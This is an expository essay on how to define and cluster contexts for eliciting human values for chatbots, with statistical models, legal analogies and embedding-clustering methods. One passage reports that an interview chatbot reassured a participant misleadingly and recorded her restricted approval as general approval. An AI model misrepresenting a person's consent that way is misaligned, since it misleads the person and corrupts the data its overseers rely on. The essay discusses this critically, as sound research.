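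The topic description may bring out participants' positions on abortion before they have thought about the girl. The choice type moves attention to her conflict. The card "Faith-anchored personal growth" fits that conflict because it directs the model to consider her own relationship with her faith and the importance of her conscience. The same card could guide a reply to a Christian who is considering divorce, or to a soldier with religious doubts about fighting. But the choice type leaves out her deadline. Someone can think about a divorce for another year, while the girl has only weeks. A model that has learned only to support patient reflection could seriously harm her.

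The trial offers some evidence that experience with a topic matters. Klingefjord and colleagues found 60 conversations in which the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among them, at 22%. Experience did not lead everyone to the same answer, since the 60 conversations produced 20 distinct values. But if the description leaves out the topic, a designer has no reason to look for the views of people who have experience with it.

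The message is identical in both rows, but the role assigned in the practice description greatly changes which response seems appropriate. "Pastoral guidance" favors helping the person follow religious teaching, while "clinician" favors respecting the patient's decision. A designer should use a practice when the deployment supplies one, for instance when a hospital runs the chatbot, and be much more reluctant to infer one from a single message.

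For a general chatbot, the best default is probably to use a choice type, adding back any fact about the topic that would change the advice. Here the description would be "When advising someone who must soon decide whether to act against their convictions".

A choice type should also make clear whose choice it describes. "Forbidden thrills" describes the user's choice, and feeling fully alive is something the user would attend to. "When advising someone in distress" describes the adviser's choice. The abortion scenario involves both kinds of choice, since the girl is deciding what to do and the chatbot is deciding how to help. In the trial, one policy was to help her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. An adviser could well look for that, but it would make little sense on a card about the girl's own decision unless someone rewrote it from her point of view.

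### Four drafting rules

The examples so far suggest some rules for writing descriptions. All the descriptions in this table are invented except "Forbidden thrills".

| Rule | Failed description | Repaired description |
|---|---|---|
| No verdict in the wording | When stopping a girl from making a terrible mistake | When advising someone about a decision they can't undo |
| No incidental detail | When a ten-year-old boy plays on his computer instead of doing his homework | When helping a parent motivate a reluctant child |
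| One choice per description | When helping someone decide about a pregnancy and tell her parents | When helping someone decide whether to continue a pregnancy; separately, when helping someone tell their family unwelcome news |
| Recognisable to participants | Forbidden thrills | When someone is drawn to something exciting that could hurt them |

A context description that contains a verdict settles the vote in advance. If the context is about stopping a terrible mistake, hardly anyone will think that respecting the girl's decision is the wiser value. It is just as easy to write a description with the opposite bias, such as "When helping a girl escape the pressure of her religion". Klingefjord and colleagues measured how ideological the participants' first answers were by having a model look for political slogans, strong judgments about other people's lives, and attempts to persuade the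 reader. A designer could run the same check on context descriptions. The designer could also show the description to people on both sides of the dispute and ask whether they would apply it to the same messages.

Even when aiming for neutral wording, the writer should keep a moral word if it is also the most accurate description of what happened. For example, "abuse" contains a judgment, but replacing it with "marital disagreement" would introduce a worse one.

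To identify incidental details, the writer can change one fact at a time and ask whether the ranking of values would change. The computer probably doesn't matter, since a boy who reads comics instead of doing his homework raises the same problem. The boy's age might matter, because advice about a ten-year-old may be wrong for a seventeen-year-old. If the writer isn't sure, it is safer to keep the detail until participants have judged both versions, because removing it applies their votes to people they never considered.

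A context description that contains two choices creates what survey designers call a double-barrelled question. A participant may think one value is wiser for deciding about the pregnancy and another is wiser for telling the parents, but the trial's voting options gave no way to express this. Splitting the description doesn't require splitting the scenario, because one message can fall under both contexts.

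Recognition is the hardest to achieve because removing detail makes a description more abstract. Edelman's draft contains a useful test. To check whether someone has an attentional policy in a context, he would ask about recent moments in that context and the options the person found by using the policy. If most participants can't remember a moment in the context, from their own lives or the life of someone they know, they probably don't understand the description well enough to vote on it. Many people would have to guess what "Forbidden thrills" means, although the institute wrote it as a tag and never put it on a ballot.

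A good place to start a context description is with the words people use for their own difficulties. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 researchers to keep diaries of moments when a language model's response didn't fit the situation. The participants experienced them less as abstract ethical violations than as unexpected responses, failed tasks and social breakdowns. A description such as "When someone wants to vent and doesn't want advice" is closer to that experience than "When balancing empathy against helpfulness".

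Participants could also see two or three very different scenarios beside each description. If "motivate a reluctant child" appears with the homework message and one about the violin, participants can see that homework isn't essential. The examples need to be chosen carefully, because people may treat anything the examples share as part of the context.

### Who sets the limits of a value

In a talk about the method, Klingefjord describes participants as reasoning about where their values apply. The participant who would accept "Religious Adherence" only for Christians was doing this, and the interviewer did not know how to handle her answer.

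The chatbot had asked her what changes she would suggest, and the procedure lets participants revise a card until they are satisfied, but the chatbot did not add her limit to the card. Instead, it assured her that ChatGPT would respect other users' beliefs as well as hers, then narrowed the question to her own conversations with ChatGPT, and treated her "only with fellow Christians" as approval.

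The reassurance was misleading. The interview had opened by asking how ChatGPT should respond to a girl's question, and the trial was building a shared graph to guide replies to other people. Asking a participant whether a card suits her own chats is a question about personalisation, and her answer doesn't give permission to use the card elsewhere. The mistake was easy to make because a values card has no place to record where its author would not apply it.

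The interviewer's limit combined two claims. She declined to endorse the card for Muslims and Buddhists, and she thought it would be wrong for anyone to encourage them in their faith. A designer can record the first claim as an abstention without agreeing with the second. Her support then counts only in contexts about Christian users, and a Muslim participant who wrote a similar card could support it for Muslims. The second claim is about how a model should treat other people, so other participants should have a chance to reject it.

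Asking participants for the limits of a value takes little effort. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's post on WiseLLama, most people find it easier to say when honesty doesn't make sense than to find the limits of a content moderation policy. An interviewer could ask "When would this stop being the important thing?" before showing the finished card, and store the answer with it. The person who writes the context descriptions could then look for limits that many participants share.

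Arzberger and colleagues give users a larger role. Their participants collected the scenarios themselves over two weeks, then met in small groups to work out which values had been at risk. This brings in situations a designer might never think of. But the participants came from the researchers' academic networks, and each workshop took about three hours, many times longer than taking part in the moral graph trial. As a practical compromise, a small group could draft the descriptions and a larger sample could check them. The designer would still decide which suggested limits to adopt, and so keep some power over the outcome.

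### When the adviser is a model

Even a well-drafted description can leave out who is acting. Klingefjord and colleagues worry that the best value in a given context may be different for a person than for a model. Their example is therapy, where an AI system's ideal role may differ from a human therapist's.

The trial's interview makes this difference easy to miss because it turns stories from participants' lives into instructions for ChatGPT, and ChatGPT can't follow some of them. Under "Igniting Curiosity", for example, ChatGPT should attend to moments when the user's eyes light up. That is good advice for a classroom teacher, but a chatbot that only exchanges text can't see the user's eyes.

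Other differences are less visible. A friend who advises the girl to wait can call her the next morning, but a chatbot may never hear from her again. Klingefjord and colleagues also point out that one conversational agent may be talking with hundreds of millions of people, which no human adviser has done. If a model's answers reflect an unusual view about faith, they affect everyone who asks, not just the few people a friend would advise.

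A designer could name the adviser in the description and collect votes on both "When a friend advises someone in distress" and "When a chatbot advises someone in distress". If the same values win, one context can cover both cases. If different values win, the cases are separate contexts that the original description didn't distinguish. The votes on the chatbot version would deserve less confidence, because the method relies on people's experience of making a choice, and no participant has made this choice as a chatbot.

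## Choosing how broad a context should be

A friend advising a distressed person and a chatbot advising the same person could be treated as one context or two. Every difference between scenarios raises the same choice, and together these choices set the *granularity* of the contexts, meaning how broad or narrow they are. Narrow contexts contain few judgments each, so some values win the vote by chance. A broad context averages over situations that call for different values, so the winning value can be wrong for many of the conversations it guides.

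### Too few votes

Suppose participants cast 1,000 votes on whether value A is wiser than value B, and 60% of people favour A in every situation. The designer doesn't know this and divides the votes among several contexts. The table gives the chance of each result in any one context.

| Votes in the context | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| 15 | 79% | 0% | 21% |
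| 10 | 63% | 20% | 17% |

A will win nearly everywhere if there are ten contexts of 100 votes each, but with a hundred contexts of 10 votes each, the designer should expect about 17 wrong winners and another 20 ties. The wrong winners are also easy to mistake for real differences between contexts. If, only by chance, A wins for piano practice and B wins for violin practice, somebody will think of a reason why the two instruments call for different values.

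The moral graph trial was close to the 15-vote row. It had at most 1,500 votes for 100 edges, an average of at most 15 votes per edge.

Small contexts are much more reliable when people agree. If 90% of people favour A, ten votes produce a majority for A more than 99% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues report that participants overwhelmingly agreed about the direction of the edges, which is reassuring, although a pair of values only became an edge if most voters agreed on it.

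### Averaging over real differences

Now suppose support for A varies by situation, with 90% of people favouring it in half of the situations and 30% in the other half. For example, A might be curiosity and B discipline, where half of the messages come from parents whose child is bored by homework and half from parents whose child keeps running into the road.

If one broad context covers both kinds of message equally, it shows 60% support for A. A wins, and the model gets the wrong value in half of the situations. The total is the same as in the first example, where A was right everywhere, so it can't distinguish the two cases. More votes don't reveal the difference either, and they make the result look secure, since the margin of error with 1,000 votes is about three percentage points. If participants approve or reject each card separately, and see two cards in different mixes of situations,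 pooling the votes can put one card ahead even when the other has the higher approval rate in every situation.

Some averaging is harmless. If support for A is 90% in one half of a broad context and 60% in the other, overall support is 75%. That figure is 15 points off in both halves, but A is the right winner in both. For a model that only retrieves the top card, a difference in support matters only if it changes the winner.

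### Both errors in one formula

Let p_s be the share of people who would favour A in situation s, p̄ the average of those shares over a context, and p̂ the share that the designer observes in n votes. If each vote concerns a situation drawn at random from the context, and the designer uses p̂ for all of them, the average squared error is

E[(p̂ − p_s)²] = p̄(1 − p̄)/n + average of (p_s − p̄)²

The first term is the sampling variance, which shrinks as the number of votes, n, grows. The second is the difference between situations within the context. It doesn't depend on n, so only changing the context's boundary can reduce it.

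For the context whose two halves have 90% and 30% support, 1,000 votes give a sampling variance of 0.00024 and a within-context difference of 0.09. The typical error is the square root of their sum, about 30 percentage points, and nearly all of it comes from the within-context difference. Splitting the context into its two halves, with 500 votes each, removes that difference and reduces the typical error to below 2 points.

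Splitting a context into equal halves roughly doubles the sampling variance, because each half has half the votes. The split reduces the total error only if the gap in support between the halves is larger than about

2√(p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

With average support of 60%, the gap must be at least 22 points for 20 votes, but only 3 points for 1,000. So the right breadth depends on how many people have voted. A designer can begin with broad contexts and split them as votes accumulate. This fits Klingefjord and colleagues' requirement that their method produce values that are more precise and relevant to more contexts as more people contribute judgments.

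The designer has to estimate the gap from the same votes. The threshold in the formula equals one standard error of the observed gap, so chance alone will often produce a gap of that size. A significance test or a fresh set of votes can show whether the gap is real.

### Borrowing votes from a broader context

A designer doesn't have to choose between counting a narrow context's votes alone and merging them into a broader one. Statisticians often use *partial pooling*, which combines the two. The estimate for a narrow context is a weighted average of its own result and the result for its parent, the broader context that contains it:

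estimate = w × (share in the narrow context) + (1 − w) × (share in the parent)

w = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

Here n is the number of votes in the narrow context, σ² is the variance of a single vote, and τ² measures how much true support varies among the narrow contexts under the same parent. When a narrow context has few votes, its estimate moves towards the parent's, an adjustment that statisticians call shrinkage, but with many votes the estimate depends mostly on the context's own result.

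In an invented parent context, "When advising someone about a relationship", 60% of votes favour working things out together (value A) over putting one's own safety first (value B). The variance of a single vote, σ², is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If support in the narrower contexts typically differs from the parent's by 10 percentage points, τ² is 0.1² = 0.01 and σ²/τ² is 24. The parent therefore counts as much as 24 extra votes.

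One of the narrower contexts, "When someone's partner has threatened them", has ten votes, three of them for A. The weight w is 10/34, or about 0.29, so the estimated support for A is 0.29 × 30% + 0.71 × 60%, or 51%. A narrowly wins, although the people who considered threats preferred B by seven to three. With 100 votes and the same 30% support for A, w rises to 0.81, the estimate falls to 36%, and B wins.

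Most people would be appalled by the first of these results. The formula assumes that the narrow contexts are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing any votes, the designer has no reason to expect any of them to differ from the parent more than the others do, or in a particular direction. That may be true of advice about in-laws and advice about housework, but it is plainly false of threats.

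Measuring the variation doesn't reliably reveal the mistake. If 19 narrow contexts have 62% support for A and the one about threats has 20%, their average is 60% and the standard deviation is about 9 points. This is close to the 10 points in the example, so it doesn't alert the designer to the problem. The formula works much better when the variation is large throughout. In the case with 90% and 30% support, the parent counts for less than three votes, so even ten votes in a narrow context mostly determine its estimate.

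Partial pooling is therefore a good default for contexts that differ in ordinary ways. If there is an obvious reason to expect a context to be different, it should have its own votes or a different parent. But the formula doesn't determine which parent to use. The parent of the Christian girl's question could be other questions about abortion, other questions from Christians, or other messages from people in distress, and voters may favour a different value in each.

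### Did values transfer between the trial's scenarios?

Broad contexts lose little if the same values suit many situations. The trial's best evidence on this is the test mentioned earlier, in which participants endorsed 38.2% of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3% of those from the other two.

Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values generalize. They argue that if the cards had been tied to the details of a scenario, participants would have selected only cards from their own scenario. They also cite the Ritalin demonstration, in which cards from the trial guided a conversation on a new topic. The demonstration is weaker evidence because one of the three researchers played the parent.

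The two percentages would also be almost equal if participants had ignored context. Someone who likes a card about autonomy may endorse it without asking whether it suits a question about abortion or homework. Participants rejected more than 60% of the cards, so they weren't approving everything, but they could have rejected cards that were far from their own values without thinking about the scenario.

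The way the program chose the cards makes the two readings harder to tell apart. It collected the 12 cards with the most votes per showing and the 12 newest cards, ranked these 24 by how similar they were to the participant's own value, and showed the participant the top six. It measured similarity with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts have similar lists. Participants therefore saw a card from another scenario only if it was closer than most of the 24 to what they had just said. Someone who had asked for accuracy about the weapons at the January 6th riot would rarely have seen a card about faith, so the trial hardly tested whether people reject values that don't fit.

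The question also differed from the one used to create an edge in the moral graph, which records how people rank values. A parent can think that curiosity and discipline are both wise to apply to homework and to road safety, and still rank them differently in the two cases. Endorsing both values in both cases therefore doesn't show that the ranking transfers.

A better test would show people randomly chosen cards, including some poor fits, and ask each person to judge the same cards for two scenarios. If participants endorsed "Igniting Curiosity" for the homework question but rejected it for the weapons question, they would clearly be paying attention to context. Any card they still endorsed for both would then be good evidence of transfer. Without such a test, the published result only weakly supports broad contexts.

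### Time, auditing and new situations

At the trial's rate of three votes per participant, putting 100 votes behind each of 100 edges would take more than 3,300 people, each spending about 15 minutes. If the designer split every context into ten and wanted the same number of votes for each, it would take more than 33,000 people. In the trial, the language model processed about 35,000 tokens, or pieces of text, for each participant. A designer could run fewer interviews by asking some people only to vote, but those people would still have to read two cards and a story for each vote.

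Breadth also affects how easily outsiders can audit the result. Klingefjord and colleagues want any user to be able to trace a model's reply back to the values behind it and the people who supported them. Narrow contexts make this simple for a single reply, because the votes concern a case much like the user's own. But there would be thousands of them, and nobody will read that many to look for gaps and contradictions.

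Broad contexts make a shorter list, but someone has to interpret each entry. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, describes this problem for values. Guidelines often state values in general language, so developers have to interpret them for each system, and the results may be inconsistent. A context such as "When giving advice" would leave just as much to interpretation. Partial pooling is hard to audit for a different reason, because the designer would have to explain to seven out of ten voters why the other value won.

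Broad contexts have a clear advantage when a model meets a situation that nobody anticipated, because the situation will probably match a broad context but not a narrow one. If the designer keeps both, the model can use the narrowest matching context and fall back on its broader parent when the narrow one has too few votes.

The fallback can't be better than the votes in the parent context. Klingefjord and colleagues give Instagram's recommender system, which influences what billions of people pay attention to, as an example of a moral situation no human has faced. The context "When recommending something to someone" would technically cover it, but the people who voted may have been thinking about recommending a film to a friend.

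### Is "use the most specific level" a neutral rule?

A designer might hope to avoid all these judgments by always using the most specific context available. American judges have argued about a similar rule for decades. In a 1989 US Supreme Court case, Michael claimed to be the biological father of a girl named Victoria, but California law treated her mother's husband, Gerald, as the father. Michael argued that the Constitution protected his relationship with Victoria.

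In *Michael H. v. Gerald D.*, Michael lost his claim to parental rights over a child whose mother was married to another man. The Constitution doesn't list such a right, so the justices asked whether American tradition had protected it. The answer depended on how broadly they described the right. Justice Antonin Scalia asked about natural fathers in Michael's situation and found that tradition gave them no parental rights. Justice William Brennan, who dissented, asked about parenthood, which tradition clearly does protect.

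In footnote 6 of his opinion, Scalia defended his choice with the general rule that judges should use "the most specific level" at which a relevant tradition can be found. He asked why Brennan had stopped at parenthood rather than going on to family relationships, or even emotional attachments in general. Broad traditions give vague guidance, he argued, so judges can use them to impose their own views. Only Chief Justice William Rehnquist joined this footnote. Justices Sandra Day O'Connor and Anthony Kennedy joined the rest of the opinion but pointed out that the Court had sometimes described traditions more broadly. Brennan objected that under Scalia's rule the Court would never have protected even a married couple's use of contraceptives, though Scalia maintained that his rule was consistent with the decision protecting that use.

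Tribe and Dorf (1990), in *Levels of Generality in the Definition of Rights*, replied that there is no most specific level. Scalia's description left out Michael's long if sporadic relationship with the mother and the fair amount of time he had spent with his daughter, which many people would consider important. If we start from a description that includes those facts and drop the relationships, we get Scalia's category. If we drop the adultery instead, we get fathers who have played a major part in their child's life, which is close to Brennan's category. Both are broader than the starting point, and specificity gives us no reason to prefer one over the other.

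The same difficulty arises whenever no tradition fits a case exactly. If no tradition covers a right under two conditions together, a judge has to decide which condition to drop. In Tribe and Dorf's example of abortion, the next most specific tradition could concern women's reproductive freedom or the treatment of fetuses, and these lead to opposite conclusions.

A designer who tries to apply the rule to the Christian girl's message has the same problem. Her exact situation will have very few votes, so the designer must broaden the context by dropping either her religion or the topic of abortion. In the earlier invented example with four messages, grouping by religion and grouping by topic produced entirely different winners. "Use the most specific level" doesn't determine which grouping to use, so the rule isn't neutral, and it can hide the value judgment involved in choosing one.

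Later cases also suggest that the rule constrains judges less than Scalia hoped. *The Levels-of-Generality Game* (Siegel, 2025) examines recent cases in which conservative justices claimed that detailed history limits a judge's discretion. One of them, *Bruen* (2022), required gun laws to be consistent with the country's historical tradition of regulating firearms. An appeals court then struck down a law that disarms people under domestic-violence restraining orders, because it found no historical tradition of such laws. In *Rahimi* (2024), eight justices reversed that decision by asking whether the law was consistent with the principles behind the tradition. Siegel, a critic of these decisions, argues that the justices moved to a higher level of generality to avoid an embarrassing result. The move may well have been right, but judges can't use a rule of specificity to decide when to make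 it.

Scalia reasonably asked anyone who rejects his rule to at least announce another criterion. Tribe and Dorf propose looking at the reasons for earlier decisions as well as their outcomes, and settling on a level of generality before testing the new claim against it. They admit that this still involves value judgments. For contexts, the designer would decide which broader context each narrow one belongs to before counting the votes, and publish the reasons. The designer could still choose badly, but couldn't choose a broader context because of the value that wins there.

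Tribe and Dorf also borrow a useful idea about exceptions from the philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos. When a theorem has a counterexample, it is better to find the step in the proof that fails, and limit the theorem to cases where that step holds, than to just list the exception. For example, the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees on a flat surface but to more on a sphere, because the proof relies on an assumption about parallel lines that fails on a sphere. Limiting the theorem to surfaces where the assumption holds is better than adding "except on spheres", which leaves the faulty step unexamined and may miss other exceptions.

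A designer can narrow a context in the same way. Suppose most people vote for curiosity in "When helping a parent motivate a reluctant child", and then someone mentions a boy who stopped doing his homework when his grandfather died. Adding "unless a grandparent has died" excludes that boy but not a child who is ill or whose parents are divorcing. The people who voted for curiosity probably assumed that the child could do the work and didn't want to. Adding that assumption to the description excludes all three children.

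Tribe and Dorf note that the comparison with mathematics is limited because people can dispute whether something is an exception in law. Participants could do the same here. Some may think that a grieving boy needs his homework routine, or that a curious project would help him. The designer should therefore collect votes on the bereaved boy's case before excluding it from the context.

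## Clustering prompts with embeddings

A designer can sort thirty prompts by hand, but with thirty thousand, a program has to propose the groups, usually by comparing embeddings. The designer chooses which text to embed, runs it through an embedding model, measures how similar the resulting embeddings are, groups the similar ones, chooses the number of groups, and reads samples from each. Every step can change which prompts are grouped together, so even a designer who accepts the default settings is deciding which prompts count as the same context.

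### Which text to embed

The simplest text to embed is the user's own words. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised language models, clusters the first message of each conversation. This needs no interpretation, but most of the words in a message are about its topic, and two people who face the same kind of choice may use few of the same words.

The alternative is to have a language model extract a short description first, then embed that description. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) does this with 11,667 checklist items for judging chatbot replies. Two items may both check whether a reply acknowledges something the user asked to exclude, yet share almost no words because they come from different conversations. Embedding an abstract description of each item can place them in the same cluster.

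For value elicitation, the extracted text would be a context string such as "When advising someone in distress". The model can extract several strings from one prompt, whereas an embedding of the whole prompt has only one position. The Christian girl's message could therefore belong to both a group about distress and a group about faith.

The instructions for the extraction then matter a great deal. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), a system for finding out what people use chatbots for, tells a model to keep as much detail as possible, for example by writing "Compare Sony A80J vs LG C1" and not "Compare TVs". That is sensible for its purpose, but it would make topics even more prominent. An instruction to generalise carries the opposite risk, because the model may leave out details such as the girl's deadline, which no clustering method can recover.

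Wording that every string shares can also distort the comparison, because strings that all begin "When advising someone" will look somewhat alike. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) removes shared headings from descriptions of contest entries before embedding and clustering the descriptions. A designer could remove a standard opening phrase in the same way.

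### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the invented embeddings (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2), the top is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 and both lengths are 3, so the similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 1 means the embeddings point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Real embeddings contain many more numbers, with 3,072 each in PRISM-X. Programs that need a distance often use 1 − cos(a, b).

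A similarity of 0.80 has no fixed meaning, because one embedding model may score the same pairs of prompts higher than another does. The designer has to look at actual pairs before choosing a threshold.

### Three ways to form groups

In *k-means*, the designer chooses the number of groups, k. The program places k centres among the embeddings, often on randomly chosen prompts, and assigns each prompt to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average of its prompts' embeddings and reassigns the prompts, repeating these two steps until no prompt changes group. Different starting centres can produce different groups, much as different starting contexts did when a designer revised contexts and values in turn. Designers therefore usually run k-means several times and keep the grouping whose prompts lie closest to their centres overall.

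K-means assigns every prompt to a cluster, even if it fits none of them well. If only one person asks what to do with a stranger's diary, that prompt joins the cluster with the nearest centre, however far away it is, and shifts that centre slightly towards itself.

*Agglomerative clustering* starts with each prompt in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. The designer chooses when to stop, either at a number of groups or at a similarity threshold. With a threshold, a prompt that is unlike all the others stays alone, and the designer has to decide whether to collect votes on a context that contains only one prompt. The merges also form a tree, which is useful if the designer wants narrow contexts nested within broader ones.

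The designer must also choose a linkage rule, which defines the similarity between two groups. Single linkage uses the highest similarity between a prompt in one group and a prompt in the other, complete linkage uses the lowest, and average linkage uses the mean over all such pairs.

*HDBSCAN* looks for regions where prompts are crowded together. It works in five steps:

1. For each prompt, it finds the distance to the m-th nearest neighbour, known as the core distance. Isolated prompts have large core distances.
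2. It replaces the distance between two prompts with the largest of three numbers: the distance itself and their two core distances. This pushes isolated prompts further from everything else.
3. It builds a tree from the new distances by single linkage.
4. It follows the tree down from the largest group. If a part that breaks off has fewer prompts than a set minimum, it doesn't become a group, and its prompts drop out.
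5. It keeps the groups that persist best as the required density rises, and labels the remaining prompts as noise.

The designer sets m and the minimum group size, and the number of groups follows from them. Density is hard to measure in thousands of dimensions, so both PRISM-X and the study of checklist items compress the embeddings first, which adds more settings.

The minimum group size affects whose messages get their own context. PRISM-X sets the minimum at 1% of the messages for broad groups and 0.5% for narrow ones, but never fewer than ten. With 10,000 messages, the minimums would be 100 and 50. If 60 messages came from people whose partners had threatened them, those messages could form their own group only at the narrower setting. At the broader setting, they would join a larger group or count as noise.

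The study of checklist items puts the items HDBSCAN leaves unassigned into a separate category for those too particular to generalise. This is more accurate than forcing them into a group, but a designer of contexts should still read them, because a rare message can be the one where bad advice does the most harm.

### A linkage example

Suppose three parents write to a chatbot:

- A: "My ten-year-old refuses to do his homework."
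- B: "My ten-year-old has refused to do his homework since his grandfather died."
- C: "My ten-year-old hasn't slept properly since his grandfather died."

Their invented similarities are 0.86 for A and B, 0.84 for B and C, and 0.62 for A and C. The threshold is 0.80. All three linkage rules begin by merging A and B, the most similar pair, and then compare that group with C.

| Linkage | Similarity of {A, B} to C | Contexts |
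|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.84 | A, B and C together |
| Complete | 0.62 | A and B together, C alone |
| Average | (0.84 + 0.62) / 2 = 0.73 | A and B together, C alone |

Single linkage puts prompts A and C in one context if each is similar enough to B, even when the similarity between A and C is well below the threshold. With more prompts, a chain of similar pairs could put a ten-year-old's homework in the same context as a twenty-two-year-old's. Complete linkage prevents this by requiring every pair in a group to reach the threshold.

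But complete linkage doesn't give a good result here either. Grief probably matters more than homework to the parent who wrote B, but B is now grouped with a prompt about a boy who is merely reluctant. If the similarity of A and B had been 0.03 lower, at 0.83, complete linkage would have grouped B with C and left A alone, and the bereaved boy's parent would have gotten advice about grief instead of motivation.

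### How many groups, and do they hold together?

A common way to choose the number of groups is to try several and compare their silhouette scores. The score for one prompt is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the other prompts in its group and b is its average distance to the prompts in the nearest other group. A score near 1 means that the prompt fits its group well, and a negative score means that it is closer to another one. The contest study tries every k from 2 to 10 and calculates this score along with two similar ones.

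Cohen and colleagues point out that the score relies on embeddings, so if the clustering used the same embeddings, the score will tend to be good whether or not the groups are useful. If the embeddings mainly reflect topic, the clustering that separates topics most neatly may score best.

Published tests often don't address how many groups to use. *SPILL* (2025), which groups messages by what the user wants, assumes for simplicity that the true number of groups is known. Someone defining contexts for value judgments has no true number to use, although the number of available votes limits how many contexts they can have.

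Prompts to a general chatbot are also harder to group than these tests suggest. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025) measured how far conversations were from the centres of their groups. Conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of chatbot conversations, formed looser groups than those about insurance or code.

Somebody has to read the groups, whatever their score. Cohen and colleagues use an odd-one-out test, in which a judge sees five summaries from one group and one from another and has to pick the one that doesn't belong. In a second test, the judge sees summaries from one group and picks the description that fits them. They compared their own system, which sorts prompts without embeddings, with an embedding-based one called Urania. Urania did about as well on the odd-one-out test but much worse on the description test. It adds random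 noise to protect privacy, which may account for part of the gap. A coherent group with a poor description is a serious problem in value elicitation, because participants vote on the description.

To check contexts with the odd-one-out test, the designer should adapt it by taking the intruder from the same topic as the other messages and asking the judge which person needs a different kind of advice. Without this change, a judge who sees five messages about homework and one about a bank card can find the intruder by topic alone.

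### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

With so many settings to choose, a designer might hope for a method that reads the right groups off the distances. In "An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering" (2002), the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg considered any function that takes the distances between items and divides the items into groups that don't overlap. He proved that no such function can meet three conditions:

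- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the groups unchanged.
- Richness: every possible grouping is the result for some set of distances.
- Consistency: shrinking distances within groups and stretching distances between groups leaves the groups unchanged.

To prove the conflict, suppose a function meets all three conditions. By richness, some set of distances puts all the prompts in one group. Every distance is then within a group, so by consistency we can shrink them all to the size of the smallest without changing the groups. By richness again, some other set of distances puts each prompt in its own group. Every distance is then between groups, so by consistency we can stretch them all to the size of the largest without changing the groups. In both cases all the prompts are now equally far from one another, so the two sets of distances differ only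 in scale. Scale invariance therefore requires the same groups for both, which contradicts the different groups we started with.

Single linkage can meet any two of the conditions, depending on when it stops. Stopping at a fixed number of groups violates richness. Stopping at a fixed distance violates scale invariance, so an embedding model that places the same prompts twice as far apart can produce different contexts. Stopping at a fixed fraction of the largest distance violates consistency.

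If a clustering function gives up richness but keeps the other two properties, a designer can never use it to see that a context has become varied enough to split. This follows from another of Kleinberg's results, that such a function can never return one grouping for some distances and a finer version of it for others. Richness may otherwise seem the easiest property to give up, since nobody wants a single context for everything or a separate one for each prompt.

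Shai Ben-David and Margareta Ackerman replied in "Measures of Clustering Quality" (2008) that consistency is too strong a condition. For example, a context for parents' questions might contain messages about homework and messages about bedtime. If the messages on each topic move closer together, the context has two clear clumps, but Kleinberg's condition forbids splitting it because all the changes are within one group. Ben-David and Ackerman apply the conditions to scores for groupings instead. Their version of consistency requires only that the original grouping's score doesn't fall, so the split can score higher than the original. They proved that their versions of the three conditions are compatible, and gave several scores that meet them.

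The theorem means that a designer can't use distances alone to decide how finely to divide contexts without giving up a property that seemed reasonable. Some groupings can still be better than others. The theorem doesn't cover overlapping contexts or designers who also use votes and reasons. No result of this kind can show whether the distances reflect what matters, and embedding distances often don't.

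### Grouping by topic

Embeddings tend to group prompts by topic, which can join prompts that need different values. Take two invented messages:

- "My mother keeps forgetting her heart pills. How do I get her to take them?"
- "My mother won't take her heart pills because she says she has lived long enough. How do I get her to take them?"

These prompts will probably be very close in most embedding models. But a woman who forgets needs a reminder, while a woman who refuses may be depressed, or may have made a decision that her child ought to respect. If both prompts are treated as the same context, votes about helpful reminders will guide the reply about someone who may want to die.

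Grouping by topic also separates prompts that belong together. "Faith-anchored personal growth" could guide replies to both the Christian girl and the soldier with religious doubts about fighting, but messages about abortion and the army share so little vocabulary that a program will probably put them in different clusters.

Part of the cause may be how developers test their models. *Let LLMs Speak Embedding Languages* (2025) lists instructions for MTEB, a standard benchmark for embedding models. For clustering Reddit posts, Stack Exchange questions and newsgroup articles, the instruction is to identify the "topic or theme". A model that does well on those tasks is good at grouping by topic.

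Telling an embedding model what to look for may not change its clusters much. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,000 solutions to school maths problems. A 2023 embedding model instructed to represent the solutions by their style of step-by-step reasoning still produced groups about time, money and counting objects, much like a model with no instruction.

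They had more success with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features that people can label. They kept the 500 features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning" and clustered the solutions using only those. The resulting groups included one whose solutions used words like "First" and "Then", and another whose solutions connected their steps with "so" and "since". However, the new groups were not always easy to recognise. When a language model sorted the solutions using only the group descriptions, it placed between 55% and 75% of each new group correctly, compared with 98% for the group about money.

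Newer embedding models follow instructions better. *Lend Me Your Eyes* (Luo and Chatziafratis, 2026) tested several on two datasets. The first has 2,144 New York Times articles, which the model should group by topic when asked about topic and by country when asked about location. The score combines how well the groups match each set of labels, and a perfect match scores 100. The second has customer messages, and the model should place each message closer to one with the same emotion or one with the same intent, depending on the question. A model scores 100 if the question has no effect on its answers and 200 if it always follows the question.

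| Embedding model | News articles | Customer messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, no instruction | 55.9 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, with instruction | 68.4 | 190.0 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5, alone | 56.7 | 100.0 |
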